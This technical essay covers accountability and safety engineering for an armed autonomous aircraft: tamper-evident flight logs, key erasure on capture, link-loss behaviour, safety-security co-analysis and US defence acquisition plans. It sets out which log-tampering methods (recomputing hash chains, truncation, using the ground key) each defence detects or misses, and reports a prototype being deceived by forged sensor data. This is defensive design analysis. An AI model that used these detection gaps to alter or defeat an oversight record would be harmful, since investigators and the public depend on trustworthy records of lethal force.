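Anyone accused of a wrongful strike has a motive to edit the log, and so does an intruder who caused one. The basic protection is a hash chain. Each time the aircraft writes an entry, it computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

where m_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the digest of everything before it, || means joining the two together, and H is a hash function. If someone alters entry 100, then digest 100 no longer matches, and neither does any digest after it.

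But the formula is public, so an intruder who controls the recorder can alter entry 100 and recompute every later digest. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security design for robots controlled by language models, warns that a chain alone does not stop an attacker from deleting or replacing the log.

Changing the key as the log grows protects older entries. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes the method, which cryptographers developed in the 1990s. On the example aircraft it might work like this:

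1. Before take-off, the ground station and the aircraft share a secret key, and the ground station keeps its copy safe.
2. The aircraft uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry's digest.
3. It derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then erases the current one.
4. It repeats this for every entry.
5. After landing, investigators start from the ground station's copy, regenerate all the keys in order and check every code.

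An intruder who takes over at entry 5,000 finds only the current key. They can forge entries from then on but cannot work backwards to the key for entry 4,999, a property engineers call forward integrity.

The third measure is to send digests off the aircraft while it flies. Once someone else holds digest 5,000, nobody can change the first 5,000 entries without producing a mismatch. The interval between transmissions determines how many recent entries could be lost unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk system might send a digest after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator only one per mission.

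| What someone does to the log | Hash chain alone | With changing keys | With digests held elsewhere as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one old entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Breaks in, edits an earlier entry and recomputes the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Uses the ground station's starting key to rewrite the log | Missed | Missed | Detected for entries covered by a digest |
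| Cuts off the end of the log | Missed | Missed | Detected only back to the last digest |
| Writes a false entry at the time | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third row matters most for public trust. The armed force that runs the aircraft also holds the starting key, and it is an interested party if the aircraft has killed civilians. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same point about commercial cloud services, where integrity checks often assume that the operator is honest. The force could send its digests to an inspector general, a court or an ally. If each entry includes a random value, the digests reveal almost nothing about the contents, so secrecy is a weak reason not to share them.

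A truncated log is harder to deal with. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a separate security module that counts how much key material the log has used. If the count exceeds what the surviving entries account for, some entries are missing. But the module helps only if investigators recover it, and an adversary who holds the aircraft can destroy both the module and the log. Without the module, if the ground station has received no digest since 14:03, investigators cannot tell whether the aircraft stopped recording at 14:04 or its captors deleted the next 20 minutes of entries.

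None of these methods can establish whether an entry was true when the aircraft wrote it. If a spoofer shifts the aircraft's satellite position by 900 metres, the log will contain an authenticated false position. The main defence is evidence from sources that the same attacker is unlikely to control, such as the ground station, another aircraft or the recorder's own sensors. Kang and colleagues recommend sending the evidence for high-impact systems through a one-way channel, so that the software under observation can add to the record but not rewrite it. The Defense Science Board described a related arrangement on Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes carried, in which a second processor runs beside the one in control and can record its inputs and sequence of decisions.

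### How much the example aircraft can store and send

Suppose each entry takes two kilobytes and the aircraft writes ten a second. Over a six-hour flight that is

2 kB × 10 × 21,600 s = 432 MB

or 216,000 entries. A 32-byte digest and a 32-byte authentication code for each one add about 14 megabytes. Video compressed to four megabits a second adds 10.8 gigabytes, 25 times as much as the log. At 20,000 missions a year, the whole fleet would produce about 8.6 terabytes of log entries and 216 terabytes of video. These are ordinary amounts for a data centre, and a memory card can hold a single flight.

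The radio link is a tighter limit. Sending every entry live would take 160 kilobits a second. If the aircraft can spare only 40, or five kilobytes a second, because the link also carries video and commands, it can send a quarter of the log live. A signed digest takes about 100 bytes, so the aircraft can easily send one every second, even on a bad link.

During a 30-minute outage, when no operator can supervise it, the system accumulates 18,000 entries, or 36 megabytes, and nobody else holds a digest of any of them. Sending those entries afterwards would take two hours of the spare capacity, and new ones would arrive four times as fast as the system could send them. It should therefore send the latest digest first, then whatever concerns the use of force. The entries for the 20 seconds around a missile release, plus the classifier's image, total about 550 kilobytes and would take less than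 two minutes to send.

If the aircraft crashes 20 minutes into an outage, the last 24 megabytes are lost, along with the three quarters of the earlier log that it never sent. A crash-resistant recorder helps if friendly forces can reach the wreck. Over enemy territory, it might be better to pass digests and key entries to other aircraft over a short-range link. That works only when aircraft fly in groups and the enemy isn't jamming that link too.

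### Recent prototypes

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, came closest to testing such a record in a military setting. Their prototype simulated two small drones and a ground vehicle defending a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. Some programs turned radar, radio, sound and camera data into observations, and others combined these into a candidate target and then a confirmed threat. A supervisor had to authorise a response before the system could create a mission and assign it to a vehicle. Each message included a record of its origins, so someone could trace a vehicle's command back to the supervisor and the original observations.

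The main experiments had 220 valid runs. In 60 of them, the researchers gave the system conflicting evidence, delayed the camera's confirmation until it was stale, or had the supervisor refuse. The system formed no mission in any of these 60 runs, and each problem stopped the process at the expected stage. With only 20 runs of each kind, the true failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 16 per cent.

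The researchers then switched off the sensing programs and injected forged radar, radio and camera observations of a target that did not exist. The system confirmed the threat in all 20 runs and launched a mission in all ten in which the supervisor approved. An investigator who followed the chain back from the vehicle would have found a complete history leading to the forged observations.

Some smaller faults are also instructive for anyone designing a log:

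- The programs that combined evidence stamped their results with the current time, so a threat based on camera evidence up to about two seconds old looked new. A log should carry forward the age of the oldest evidence.
- When the researchers froze the safety monitor's clock at a plausible time, it never noticed that its sensors had stopped reporting. A recorder therefore needs a clock that an intruder in the main computer can't change.
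- An early version gave a new number to every reissued mission. The dispatcher treated each one as a new job, sent both drones after the same target, and they collided. As on the Vincennes, people or programs relied on a number that did not stay attached to one object.

The researchers first blamed an incomplete run and some extreme delays on the timing of camera confirmations, but an audit of the recordings traced the problem to their test software. This is limited evidence for the audit trail, because a script played the supervisor and the experiments did not include a test of whether outside investigators could reconstruct a run from the chain.

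Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) reports that a logging and governance tool for civilian software agents handled about 1,800 operations a second, with 20 processes running at once, and kept its keyed hash chain intact. The example aircraft needs only ten entries a second, although its flight computer would be weaker than a server. Quadri's company makes the tool. The tool's design assumes that the operator who holds the key is trustworthy, which an inquiry into a wrongful strike could not take for granted.

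### Recorder rules for cars and a standard for transparency

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires auditable technology but does not specify a recorder. Road regulation is more precise. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires a device that logs when the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The log's main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The device need not keep camera images, so its records may not show why a car failed to brake.

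Ordinary crash recorders store more detail over a much shorter period. In December 2024 US regulators increased the pre-crash recording they require from five seconds, sampled twice a second, to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second.

That approach would not work for a weapon. The jolt of a crash triggers a car's recorder to save its data, but nothing unusual happens on board when the example aircraft hits the wrong vehicle. The aircraft flies home normally, and reports of dead civilians may take days or weeks to arrive. The operator may also have selected the target several minutes before the missile was released. The force therefore has to keep recordings of whole flights, probably for years, including flights that seemed uneventful. This is practical at 8.6 terabytes a year without video.

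IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering body IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups that need to understand a system, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. Each programme decides which levels its system should reach. For the example aircraft, a buyer could demand a high level for investigators and a much lower one for the public. The buyer at least has to state this choice openly, whereas a general call for "transparency" lets every group assume that it is included.

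### Objections to audit trails

Based on the figures for the example aircraft, storing detailed logs appears affordable. The main constraint appears to be the data link, which programmes can manage by sending the important entries first. The common objection that detailed logs produce too much data is stronger for a $2,000 drone with a slow radio and little chance of coming back. Such a drone might send only its software version, its orders, one image of the target and a digest.

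Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a good log contains many of the secrets the aircraft carries, such as its orders and rules of engagement, plus a history of how the system responded. Encryption can reduce the danger if the aircraft is captured. The aircraft encrypts each entry with a key that can't decrypt it, and the decryption key stays on the ground, so captors can't read the old entries even if they control the computer.

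Investigators can also disclose one entry without releasing the rest. If the aircraft arranges its digests in a tree instead of a single line, proving that an entry belongs to the original log requires only about log₂(n) other digests, where n is the number of entries. For 216,000 entries, that is 18 digests, or 576 bytes. A court could check the entry for the missile release without learning anything about the others. But a force that discloses only the favourable entries can mislead people with authentic data, which is a good reason to let an independent official with a clearance read the whole log.

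Nobody will read all 120,000 flight hours of logs a year, as critics also point out, but reviewers need to read only selected parts. If operators select two targets per flight and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each selection, the review takes about 6,700 hours a year, or the work of roughly four people. Software can pick out other cases worth reading, such as selections just before the link dropped, and reviewers can add a random sample to catch what the software misses. The logs are also useful as test data. If a programme has no budget for reviewers, however, its logs will probably be of little use until after a disaster.

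The objection that audit trails shift blame to operators is the hardest to answer. A log records a person's command exactly, with a name and a time, but shows little of how a misleading display or a rushed training course influenced that person. The Vincennes case lends the objection some support. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that early accounts of the inquiry blamed the sailors and not Aegis, because the tapes showed that the system had held correct data.

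The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the crew although the inquiry had found that they misread the data. In his endorsement of the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also recommended changes to the Aegis displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Comparing the tapes with the crew's memories had exposed a design problem as well as human error. The Pentagon did not have to punish the operators because of what the record showed, though some critics will reasonably think that clearing everyone was too lenient.

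Programmes can make unfair blame less likely by recording the operator's situation as carefully as her commands. For the strike on the bus, the log should contain the blurred picture, the label "truck", the absence of a warning and how many seconds she had to decide. It should also identify who approved the classifier and who set the time limit on selections. If the log contained only "operator selects vehicle 7", an inquiry would have little evidence of anything but her mistake.

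## Where the four requirements conflict

A log this detailed is useful only if it stays readable, but the same aircraft carries anti-tamper measures meant to make its memory unreadable. Suppose separate teams write the two requirements. The anti-tamper team encrypts the whole disk with one key, which the aircraft erases when its sensors detect tampering. The audit team stores its log on that disk. Each team passes its own review, but if a crash is hard enough to set off the sensors, the aircraft erases the key and nobody can read the log.

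*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites a classification of four relations between safety and security: one can depend on the other, or the two can reinforce each other, conflict, or be independent. The example aircraft's boundary monitor depends on security, because it fails if someone has falsified the aircraft's position. Secure boot reinforces both safety and security, because the same check stops malicious software and corrupted downloads. Teams that work separately can overlook dependencies and reinforcements as well as conflicts, and may pay twice for the same protection.

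According to a white paper from fortiss, a German research institute, programmes often combine safety and security only late in development, when fewer solutions remain. One of its examples is a security mechanism that adds an unreasonable delay. If checking each command took the example aircraft an extra half-second, the aircraft would have to start its boundary turn 25 metres earlier, and the safety team would need to know that before setting the limit.

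### Erasing memory without losing the record

On one page of its 2016 report, the Defense Science Board suggested that a robot about to be compromised could erase its key data and programs, and that a second processor could serve as a black-box recorder. The Board did not explain there how the recording would survive the erasure.

The simplest solutions have serious drawbacks. If the aircraft leaves an ordinary log untouched, captors can read it. Sending the whole log live would take four times the link capacity the aircraft can spare. An operator could order the log erased remotely. Scientific American's *What High-Tech Prizes Does the Downed U.S. Drone Hold?* recounts how Russian jets brought down a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, and European Security & Defence relayed a CNN report that the drone's operators had remotely wiped its sensitive software as it descended.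 The example aircraft's operator could not send an erase command during a link outage.

A better design gives the log its own keys:

1. Before each flight, the ground station creates a pair of keys. The aircraft receives the public key, which can only encrypt. The private key, which decrypts, never leaves the ground.
2. At the start of each minute, the aircraft generates a fresh key and stores a copy encrypted with the public key. It uses the fresh key to encrypt that minute's entries, then erases it.
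3. While the link is up, the aircraft sends a digest of the encrypted log every second, plus the quarter of the entries that fit.
4. If the sensors detect tampering, the aircraft erases its working keys, including those for the link, the classifier, the mission orders and the current minute of the log. It leaves the encrypted log in place.

The log must be kept outside any storage that needs a working key, or the fourth step will destroy it. If the erasure fails, captors can read about a minute of entries.

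| Case | What the owner has | What an adversary has |
|---|---|---|
| Normal return | The whole log, with digests to check it | Nothing |
| Crash in friendly territory, link up | The whole log if the memory survives; otherwise the digests and about a quarter of the entries | Nothing |
| Capture during a 30-minute link loss | Digests and about a quarter of the entries from before the outage; nothing from the outage | The encrypted log, but no key to read it |

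In a friendly crash, the impact may well trigger the erasure. That does little harm to the investigation, because the programme keeps its own copy of every classifier version and can run the stored images through the same one.

Capture is much worse for investigators. If the captors return the wreck, as China returned the EP-3, the owner can decrypt whatever data they left. But without digests from the outage, the owner could not prove to a sceptical court that the record was complete and unaltered.

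How much the missing half-hour matters depends on a safety decision. If a target selection expires after 20 seconds without a link, the current version can fire only during those 20 seconds. The second version might attack radars throughout an outage, so the missing half-hour could contain an entire engagement. The safety team would therefore decide, perhaps without realising it, how much evidence the audit team could lose.

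The design also requires the force to manage 20,000 private keys a year and keep each one for as long as its log. If the force loses a key, nobody can read that flight's log, but keeping spare copies makes theft easier. Mechanics at a remote base cannot read the log without help from whoever holds the key. Erasure can also destroy traces of an intruder's program in working memory, so investigators might learn what a hijacked aircraft did without finding the code that hijacked it.

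### The log as a source of intelligence

Encrypting the log protects the copy on the aircraft, but readable copies accumulate in an archive on the ground. A captured aircraft holds the log of one flight, while the archive gains logs from 20,000 flights a year. Someone who stole the archive could learn which camouflage lowered the classifier's scores, how long operators usually took to decide, and which areas the aircraft avoided. The Army's command network prototype showed that ground systems are not necessarily safer than aircraft.

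The force could record less, for example by dropping the classifier's scores for rejected targets. This would make the archive less useful to a thief, but investigators could no longer tell whether the classifier had nearly labelled the truck a bus. The force could also delete logs sooner, but reports of civilian deaths may arrive after the logs are gone. Or it could divide the archive so that no single account can open all of it, but this would slow fleet-wide searches for faults. For an armed aircraft, dividing the archive seems best, because slower searches do less damage than missing evidence. An unarmed scout could reasonably keep fewer records.

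Whichever option the force chooses, it should delete the records of earlier flights from the aircraft before each take-off. This has almost no drawback once ground staff have verified their copy.

### Safe modes that an enemy can trigger

An enemy can deliberately trigger a safe mode by jamming a link, which is usually easier than shooting down an aircraft. What the enemy gains depends on how the programme has chosen to have the system respond.

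| Response to a lost link | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home at once | A brief burst of jamming ends the mission | Most of a six-hour flight may be lost |
| Circle in a safe area | The search stops while the jammer is on | Fuel, and a predictable target |
| Keep searching with the weapon locked | No attacks, but reconnaissance continues | An unsupervised aircraft over enemy territory |
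| Keep searching with the weapon active | Very little | Possible engagements that nobody can stop |

For the current version, the best approach seems to be the third response for short outages, then a return home well before the 30-minute limit. The second version would tempt commanders to choose the fourth response, because its main advantage is that it can attack without a link.

The route home creates a further conflict. If the aircraft always takes the same route, an enemy can jam the link and wait along it. Varying the route makes an ambush harder, but friendly air-defence crews need to know where to expect a returning aircraft, as the Patriot cases showed. One compromise is to choose at random from several routes agreed with the air-defence network before take-off. The force then has to keep several corridors clear and the list of routes secret.

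### Security patches and safety evidence

Safety evidence applies to the software version that engineers tested, so a patch that closes a security hole also puts some of that evidence in doubt. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes a weapon programme that was supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems could receive patches only when they returned to particular locations. As a result, some weapon systems were operating with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

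Suppose fully testing a patch for the example aircraft takes 90 days. If the programme installs the patch on day 21, the fleet flies for 69 days on incomplete safety evidence. If it waits, the fleet flies for 90 days with a known vulnerability, and when the flaw is in open-source code, the published fix may show an enemy where it is. With monthly updates, engineers would have released about three newer versions by the time the testers finished the first.

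The programme could temporarily switch off the vulnerable function, which would reduce capability but leave most of the evidence intact. As a more lasting remedy, the Defense Science Board recommended dividing software into modules that engineers can upgrade without retesting the whole system. This requires more design work at the start and works only if the modules really are independent. GAO warned that updating one component of a weapon system can affect others. A patch to the camera software might leave the flight controls untouched but delay the video by a second, so that an operator selecting a moving vehicle marks where it used to be.

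Even searching for security vulnerabilities can be hazardous. In some of the tests that GAO reviewed, a simple scan shut down parts of the system, and the testers had to stop one test for safety reasons. A security team therefore needs the safety team's agreement before it scans an armed aircraft.

### Tamper alarms in flight

At the rate assumed earlier, false tamper alarms would affect two healthy aircraft a year. They are most dangerous in flight. An enemy who learned to set off the sensors, perhaps with heat or a nearby explosion, would have a new way to bring the aircraft down.

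Requiring two sensors to agree helps. If each gives a false alarm on one mission in 10,000, and the errors are independent, both do so together on one mission in 100 million. But if each sensor notices 95 per cent of real intrusions, the pair notices only

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 per cent

If an enemy obtained two usable aircraft each year, the system would miss a real intrusion about once every five years instead of once every ten. The gain is also smaller than it looks, because the same cold or vibration could disturb both sensors, and an enemy could deliberately trigger both.

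An operator cannot confirm an alarm during a link outage, and may ignore it even when the link is working. One intrusion-detection system in GAO's review was always "red", so its users had stopped reacting to it.

The programme could instead arm the sensors only after the aircraft has stopped moving, but an enemy might damage the arming switch when shooting the aircraft down. A graded response seems better. In flight, an alarm would erase the classifier and mission keys but keep the flight-control keys, so the aircraft could still fly home. Once the aircraft had come down anywhere except an approved base, a second alarm would erase everything. This protects the most valuable software early, but it leaves the flight software unprotected until the aircraft is down, and after that too if the second erasure fails. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* takes a similar approach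 in general terms, basing its methods for resolving conflicts on defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, which is already accepted in both safety and security.

### STPA-Sec on a reconnaissance drone

An analyst who looks only for parts that might break will miss most of these conflicts, because they arise while every component works as its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. William Young and Leveson extended it to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec begins with the losses the owner cannot accept and works back to the commands that could cause them, whereas many security analyses begin with a list of threats.

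Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, applied a version of it to a small military reconnaissance drone. The analysis went roughly as follows:

1. An analyst questioned two commanders and two system designers about the mission, what would count as failure, and what they would do if parts of the drone stopped working.
2. The team ranked the unacceptable losses. Losing people or equipment because of wrong or missing information came first, then losing sensitive technology, then harm from a loss of control.
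3. It identified three hazards: no information, wrong information, and loss of control in an unacceptable area.
4. It mapped who or what controls the drone at five levels, from the mission plan down to the physical environment.
5. For each command, it asked when harm could result from not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
6. It turned the answers into constraints on how people and equipment should behave.

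The worst case for the third hazard was a drone coming down in enemy territory with minimal damage. An ordinary accident analysis would probably treat minimal damage as a good outcome, so the joint method had already exposed a conflict.

Carter and colleagues' main finding was that the integrity of the video feed should be the top priority. Losing GPS was less urgent because inertial navigation would take over, and losing the small drone itself mattered less than missing an enemy threat. This ranking is more useful than the published constraints, some of which are close to common sense, such as the requirement that planners specify a target. Methods for protecting the video were outside the study's scope. The mission was hypothetical, and Carter and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a conventional analysis.

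The fifth step works well on the example aircraft's command to erase its working keys:

| How the command goes wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The aircraft does not erase the keys after capture | The enemy can run the classifier |
| The aircraft erases them during a normal flight | A healthy aircraft loses its software |
| The aircraft erases them before it has saved the latest entries | Investigators lose the last moments of the record |
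| The erasure stops too soon | A usable copy of a key survives |

The table puts a safety failure and an audit failure beside two anti-tamper failures, although three different teams would normally look for them.

Later work goes further towards detailed design. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025), which uses an autonomous aircraft as an example, derives security properties for a whole system and maps them to specifications that engineers can verify for each subsystem. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a US guide to security risk and automatically checks pairs of safety and security constraints for conflicts.

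However, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports the criticism that STPA-Sec identifies only security goals related to safety. Stealing the classifier does not make today's flight less safe, so analysts will overlook the theft unless they list it as a loss, as Carter and colleagues did with sensitive technology. The log is even easier to overlook because it controls nothing. Analysts of the example aircraft should therefore list "investigators cannot reconstruct an engagement" as an unacceptable loss from the start.

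### Joint assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that supports a claim with narrower claims and, eventually, evidence. A joint case includes the security claims on which a safety claim depends. For the example aircraft, part of it might run like this:

- The aircraft will not leave its approved area.
- This holds if the monitor starts the turn in time.
- That holds if the position error is at most 30 metres.
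- That holds if no spoofer can shift the position further without detection.

When the security team calculates that a patient spoofer could shift the position by 900 metres, anyone who traces the argument upwards can see that the first claim no longer has support. If the two teams kept separate documents, the security team might record a moderate navigation weakness while the safety team continued to rely on the 30-metre figure.

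According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority treats a safety case as incomplete if it ignores the effects of security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The paper argues for separate terms because a security flaw can defeat a safety argument without being a kind of safety problem.

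### Whether joint analysis finds more

Much of the direct evidence comes from ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous cargo ship. Torkildson and colleagues applied three analysis methods to the model while it was still under remote control. One method examined each component's failures and vulnerabilities in turn. It mostly found single faults, such as a lost connection. Analysts can do its safety and security parts independently, so they may miss interactions.

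STPA with STPA-Sec found more problems in the interactions between components and people, such as an operator setting a departure route before the dock had given permission. A third method, based on diagrams of how people use and misuse a system, found problems of sequence, such as an operator starting work before finishing the safety and security procedures, and delayed feedback that caused commands to take effect too late. These two methods each took more than 80 hours, longer than the component method. The researchers judged that none of the three would be enough for a highly intelligent system that learns.

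*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), a follow-up study, added conventional security techniques to STPA-Sec. A data flow diagram revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components. Misuse diagrams revealed two, attack trees and business-process diagrams revealed one each, and a model of social relationships revealed none. The team also reported finding more safety risks when it did the security analysis first. This is weak evidence about the best order, because the analysis used a fuller data diagram and some of the researchers had already studied the same boat.

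These studies suggest that analysing interactions finds problems that a component list misses. Neither tested whether one joint team does better than two good separate teams that talk to each other. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* had a sounder design, with independent teams analysing the same conceptual autonomous ship, but it compared two joint methods. It noted that only a few empirical comparisons existed. A survey, *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), found no large case studies. The modelling languages it reviewed merged existing safety and security notation without adding any way to express interactions, and nobody had used them to study trade-offs with standard techniques. A programme needs help with such trade-offs when it has to choose between one sensor and two.

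### The argument for keeping the disciplines apart

In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999), Eames and Moffett used an air traffic control system to show the problems of writing the two sets of requirements independently. But they also warned against merging the disciplines. Torkildson and colleagues quote them as saying that consolidation could reduce developers' understanding of the system, and that a single combined method could conceal the very conflicts it was meant to settle.

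Suppose one team gives the tamper alarm a single risk score that combines the danger of capture with the danger of a crash. Making the sensors more sensitive reduces the danger of capture but increases the danger of a crash, so the score may barely move, and the official who accepts the risk never learns that there was a choice. If two teams scored the dangers separately, the official would see the trade-off.

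*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) proposes that safety and security teams work mostly independently and exchange specific information at agreed points. It argues against full joint analysis partly because several major security patches can arrive in less time than the analysis takes. Secrecy is another obstacle in military programmes, since many safety engineers may not have clearance to see how the anti-tamper measures work.

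By default, it seems better for the teams to do their analyses separately but be required to exchange certain information. They need a common list of unacceptable losses, and each needs to know which of its assumptions the others rely on. The anti-tamper team doesn't have to reveal how its sensors work, but it must tell the safety team how often those sensors could give a false alarm in flight, and the audit team which keys the aircraft will erase.

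## Coordinating the requirements within one programme

Separate teams will exchange the right information only if someone makes them do it while the design can still change. In a US programme, that job falls mainly to the program manager and the lead systems engineer, who is responsible for making the parts work together. They do it largely through plans due around three decisions: Milestone A, to start maturing the technology; Milestone B, to start full development; and Milestone C, to start production.

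| Document | What it settles for the example aircraft | Who would normally write it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability requirement | What the aircraft must do, such as survive a 30-minute link outage | The service that will fly it |
| Systems engineering plan | How engineers divide the aircraft into modules, and who controls the connections | Lead systems engineer |
| Safety plan | How the team finds hazards, and who may accept each level of risk | Safety lead |
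| Program protection plan | What an adversary could steal or corrupt, and how to prevent it | Program manager and lead systems engineer |
| Cybersecurity strategy | Security ratings and the route to an authorisation to operate | Cybersecurity lead |
| Anti-tamper plan | Protection level, measures and evaluation | Anti-tamper lead |
| Test and evaluation master plan | What testers will measure, with which data, ranges and red teams | Test lead |

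The anti-tamper plan and the cybersecurity strategy are both appendices to the program protection plan, according to AcqNotes' *Program Protection Plan*, a guide for acquisition staff. They therefore reach the same approver together. DAU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* explains that every system containing information technology needs a cybersecurity strategy, so in practice every autonomous system needs one. The Department of Defense tells programmes to integrate and synchronise the measures that protect critical program information before recording them in the program protection plan.

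Safety requirements enter the programme separately, because Standard 882E treats safety as part of systems engineering. None of these documents is devoted to the audit trail. To have an audit trail, a programme must put the log's format in the systems engineering plan, its keys in the program protection plan and a trial reconstruction in the test plan. Work spread over three plans can easily end up with no owner, so the program manager should name one.

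### Which plans survive the 2025–2026 reforms

In November 2025 the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promised fewer documents, reviews and approvals across US defence procurement. The main plans appear to have survived so far, since DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* in June 2026 listed no replacement for the 2020 instructions on program protection, engineering, testing and acquisition cybersecurity. AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition site, also lists a February 2026 manual on cybersecurity testing during development, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) announced a new course on program protection planning.

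In January 2026, a new joint process replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the Pentagon had reviewed the services' requirements. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.83, which sets department-wide rules on program protection, had used the old system to get anti-tamper, supply-chain and export requirements into a programme at the start, and made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for ensuring they were included. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 also cites the old system's manual. Until someone updates these references, a programme could lose its anti-tamper requirement by oversight.

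The reforms also move authority closer to the programme. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, in a memorandum that also delegated milestone decision authority, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). These executives presumably inherit the power to accept serious safety risks. The new manager for uncrewed systems described in Williams's *Under new management* (2026) might also oversee an aircraft like the one in the example.

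The strategy also plans for technical experts, including those who certify designs, to be "supervised and rated by the program leaders they support", which is more worrying for safety. The Department of War argues that too many certifiers without enough expertise have caused delays and cost overruns, and that some organisations have slipped into following checklists. The complaint is reasonable, since an expert with no stake in the schedule can keep asking for tests. But a safety lead who wants to postpone the first armed flight would now be asking the person who writes her appraisal. The existing rule that a user representative must agree to serious and high risks would then matter more, because that person comes from outside the programme's chain of command.

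### The example aircraft from concept to service

Each discipline has something to decide at every stage:

| Stage | System safety | Information assurance | Anti-tamper | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, before Milestone A | Whether the aircraft may fire without a link | Which exploitable functions to leave out | Which technology would be most damaging to lose | Which events investigators must be able to reconstruct |
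| Maturing the technology, before Milestone B | Safe actions and software control categories | Security ratings and separation between modules | A processor with a hardware root of trust | Separate storage, power and keys for the log |
| Detailed design, before the critical design review | Boundary and timing limits | How to sign and install updates | Sensor thresholds, and which keys each alarm erases | Entry format and order of transmission |
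| Testing, before Milestone C | Which remaining risks to accept | Whether to authorise operation | Whether the independent evaluation is good enough | Whether outsiders can reconstruct a test engagement |
| Service | Which updates need new safety evidence | How quickly to install patches | Which updates need a new assessment of critical technology | Who holds the keys and who reads the logs |

At the concept stage, the service writes its decisions into the capability requirement, and the program manager carries them into the first drafts of the plans. Changing a decision at this point takes little more than a few meetings. If commanders ask for the ability to fire without a link only after the design is settled, the safety team will need independent safeguards for which the aircraft may have no room. The audit team can no longer assume that engagements end within 20 seconds of losing the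 link. If the aircraft is also to choose its own targets during the outage, the programme will need two senior approvals that it had not planned for.

While the technology matures, the most important deadline is probably the release of the request for proposals, which companies use to prepare their bids. AcqNotes says a draft update of the program protection plan is due by the decision to release the request. Bidders compete on the price of everything in the request, but if the programme adds a protection later, it has to negotiate the price with the one company that already has the contract.

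The programme manager and lead systems engineer also have to choose the main processor at about this time. Suppose a board that can protect a running classifier costs $1,500 more than an ordinary one. Across 200 aircraft, the difference is $300,000. If the anti-tamper team asks for that board after the detailed design is finished, engineers have to change the cooling, wiring and software, then repeat many tests. Twenty engineers working on this for six months, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $2 million, not including the boards.

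The 2022 guidebook calls for the initial anti-tamper plan 60 days before Milestone B, while the older *Program Protection Plan Evaluation Criteria* called for it before the preliminary design review. Either date is early enough for the plan to influence the choice of processor, provided the company doing the design sees it.

During detailed design, the lead systems engineer has to settle the questions that affect more than one team. For example, the anti-tamper plan specifies which keys an alarm erases, and the safety plan and log specification must match it. A mistake here may stay hidden until production. If engineers then find that the log needs its own memory and power supply, mechanics have to open 200 finished aircraft. At 60 hours each, that takes 12,000 hours, and the aircraft cannot fly during the work.

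Programmes discover most of these mistakes in testing. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends*, Miguel Ángel de Frutos Carro of the autopilot maker UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía says that costs and delays "hit hardest" in late integration and customer acceptance, and that this work can take more resources than the design. This is a supplier's impression, without figures, but it fits what auditors found when programmes added anti-tamper protection late. By this stage, the officials accepting safety risk, authorising operation and judging the anti-tamper evaluation may be three different people. The program manager should make sure that each has seen the others' conditions, because these can conflict. For example, the authorisation to operate may depend on monthly patches when the safety approval covers only the software as tested.

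Once a system is in service, decisions come faster than the plans were designed for. With monthly updates, the four disciplines must make 48 decisions a year. If each team takes a week and they work in sequence, the reviews fill nearly the whole month between updates. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.90* (2020) tells leaders to plan for changes in cybersecurity throughout a programme's life, and the same approach would suit the other disciplines. The programme could agree in advance that new map data needs only one engineer's signature and a few automated checks, while a retrained classifier needs new safety evidence and a new assessment of critical technology. These rules could sensibly go in the life-cycle sustainment plan, which covers support in service.

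### The Defense Science Board's continuous cycle

The Defense Science Board argued in 2016 that autonomous systems need a continuous cycle instead of the stage-by-stage sequence that the milestones suggest. The cycle starts with experiments and ideas about how to use the system, and continues through requirements, design, development, testing, training, operations and maintenance. Lessons from operations then change the tactics, the requirements and the next version.

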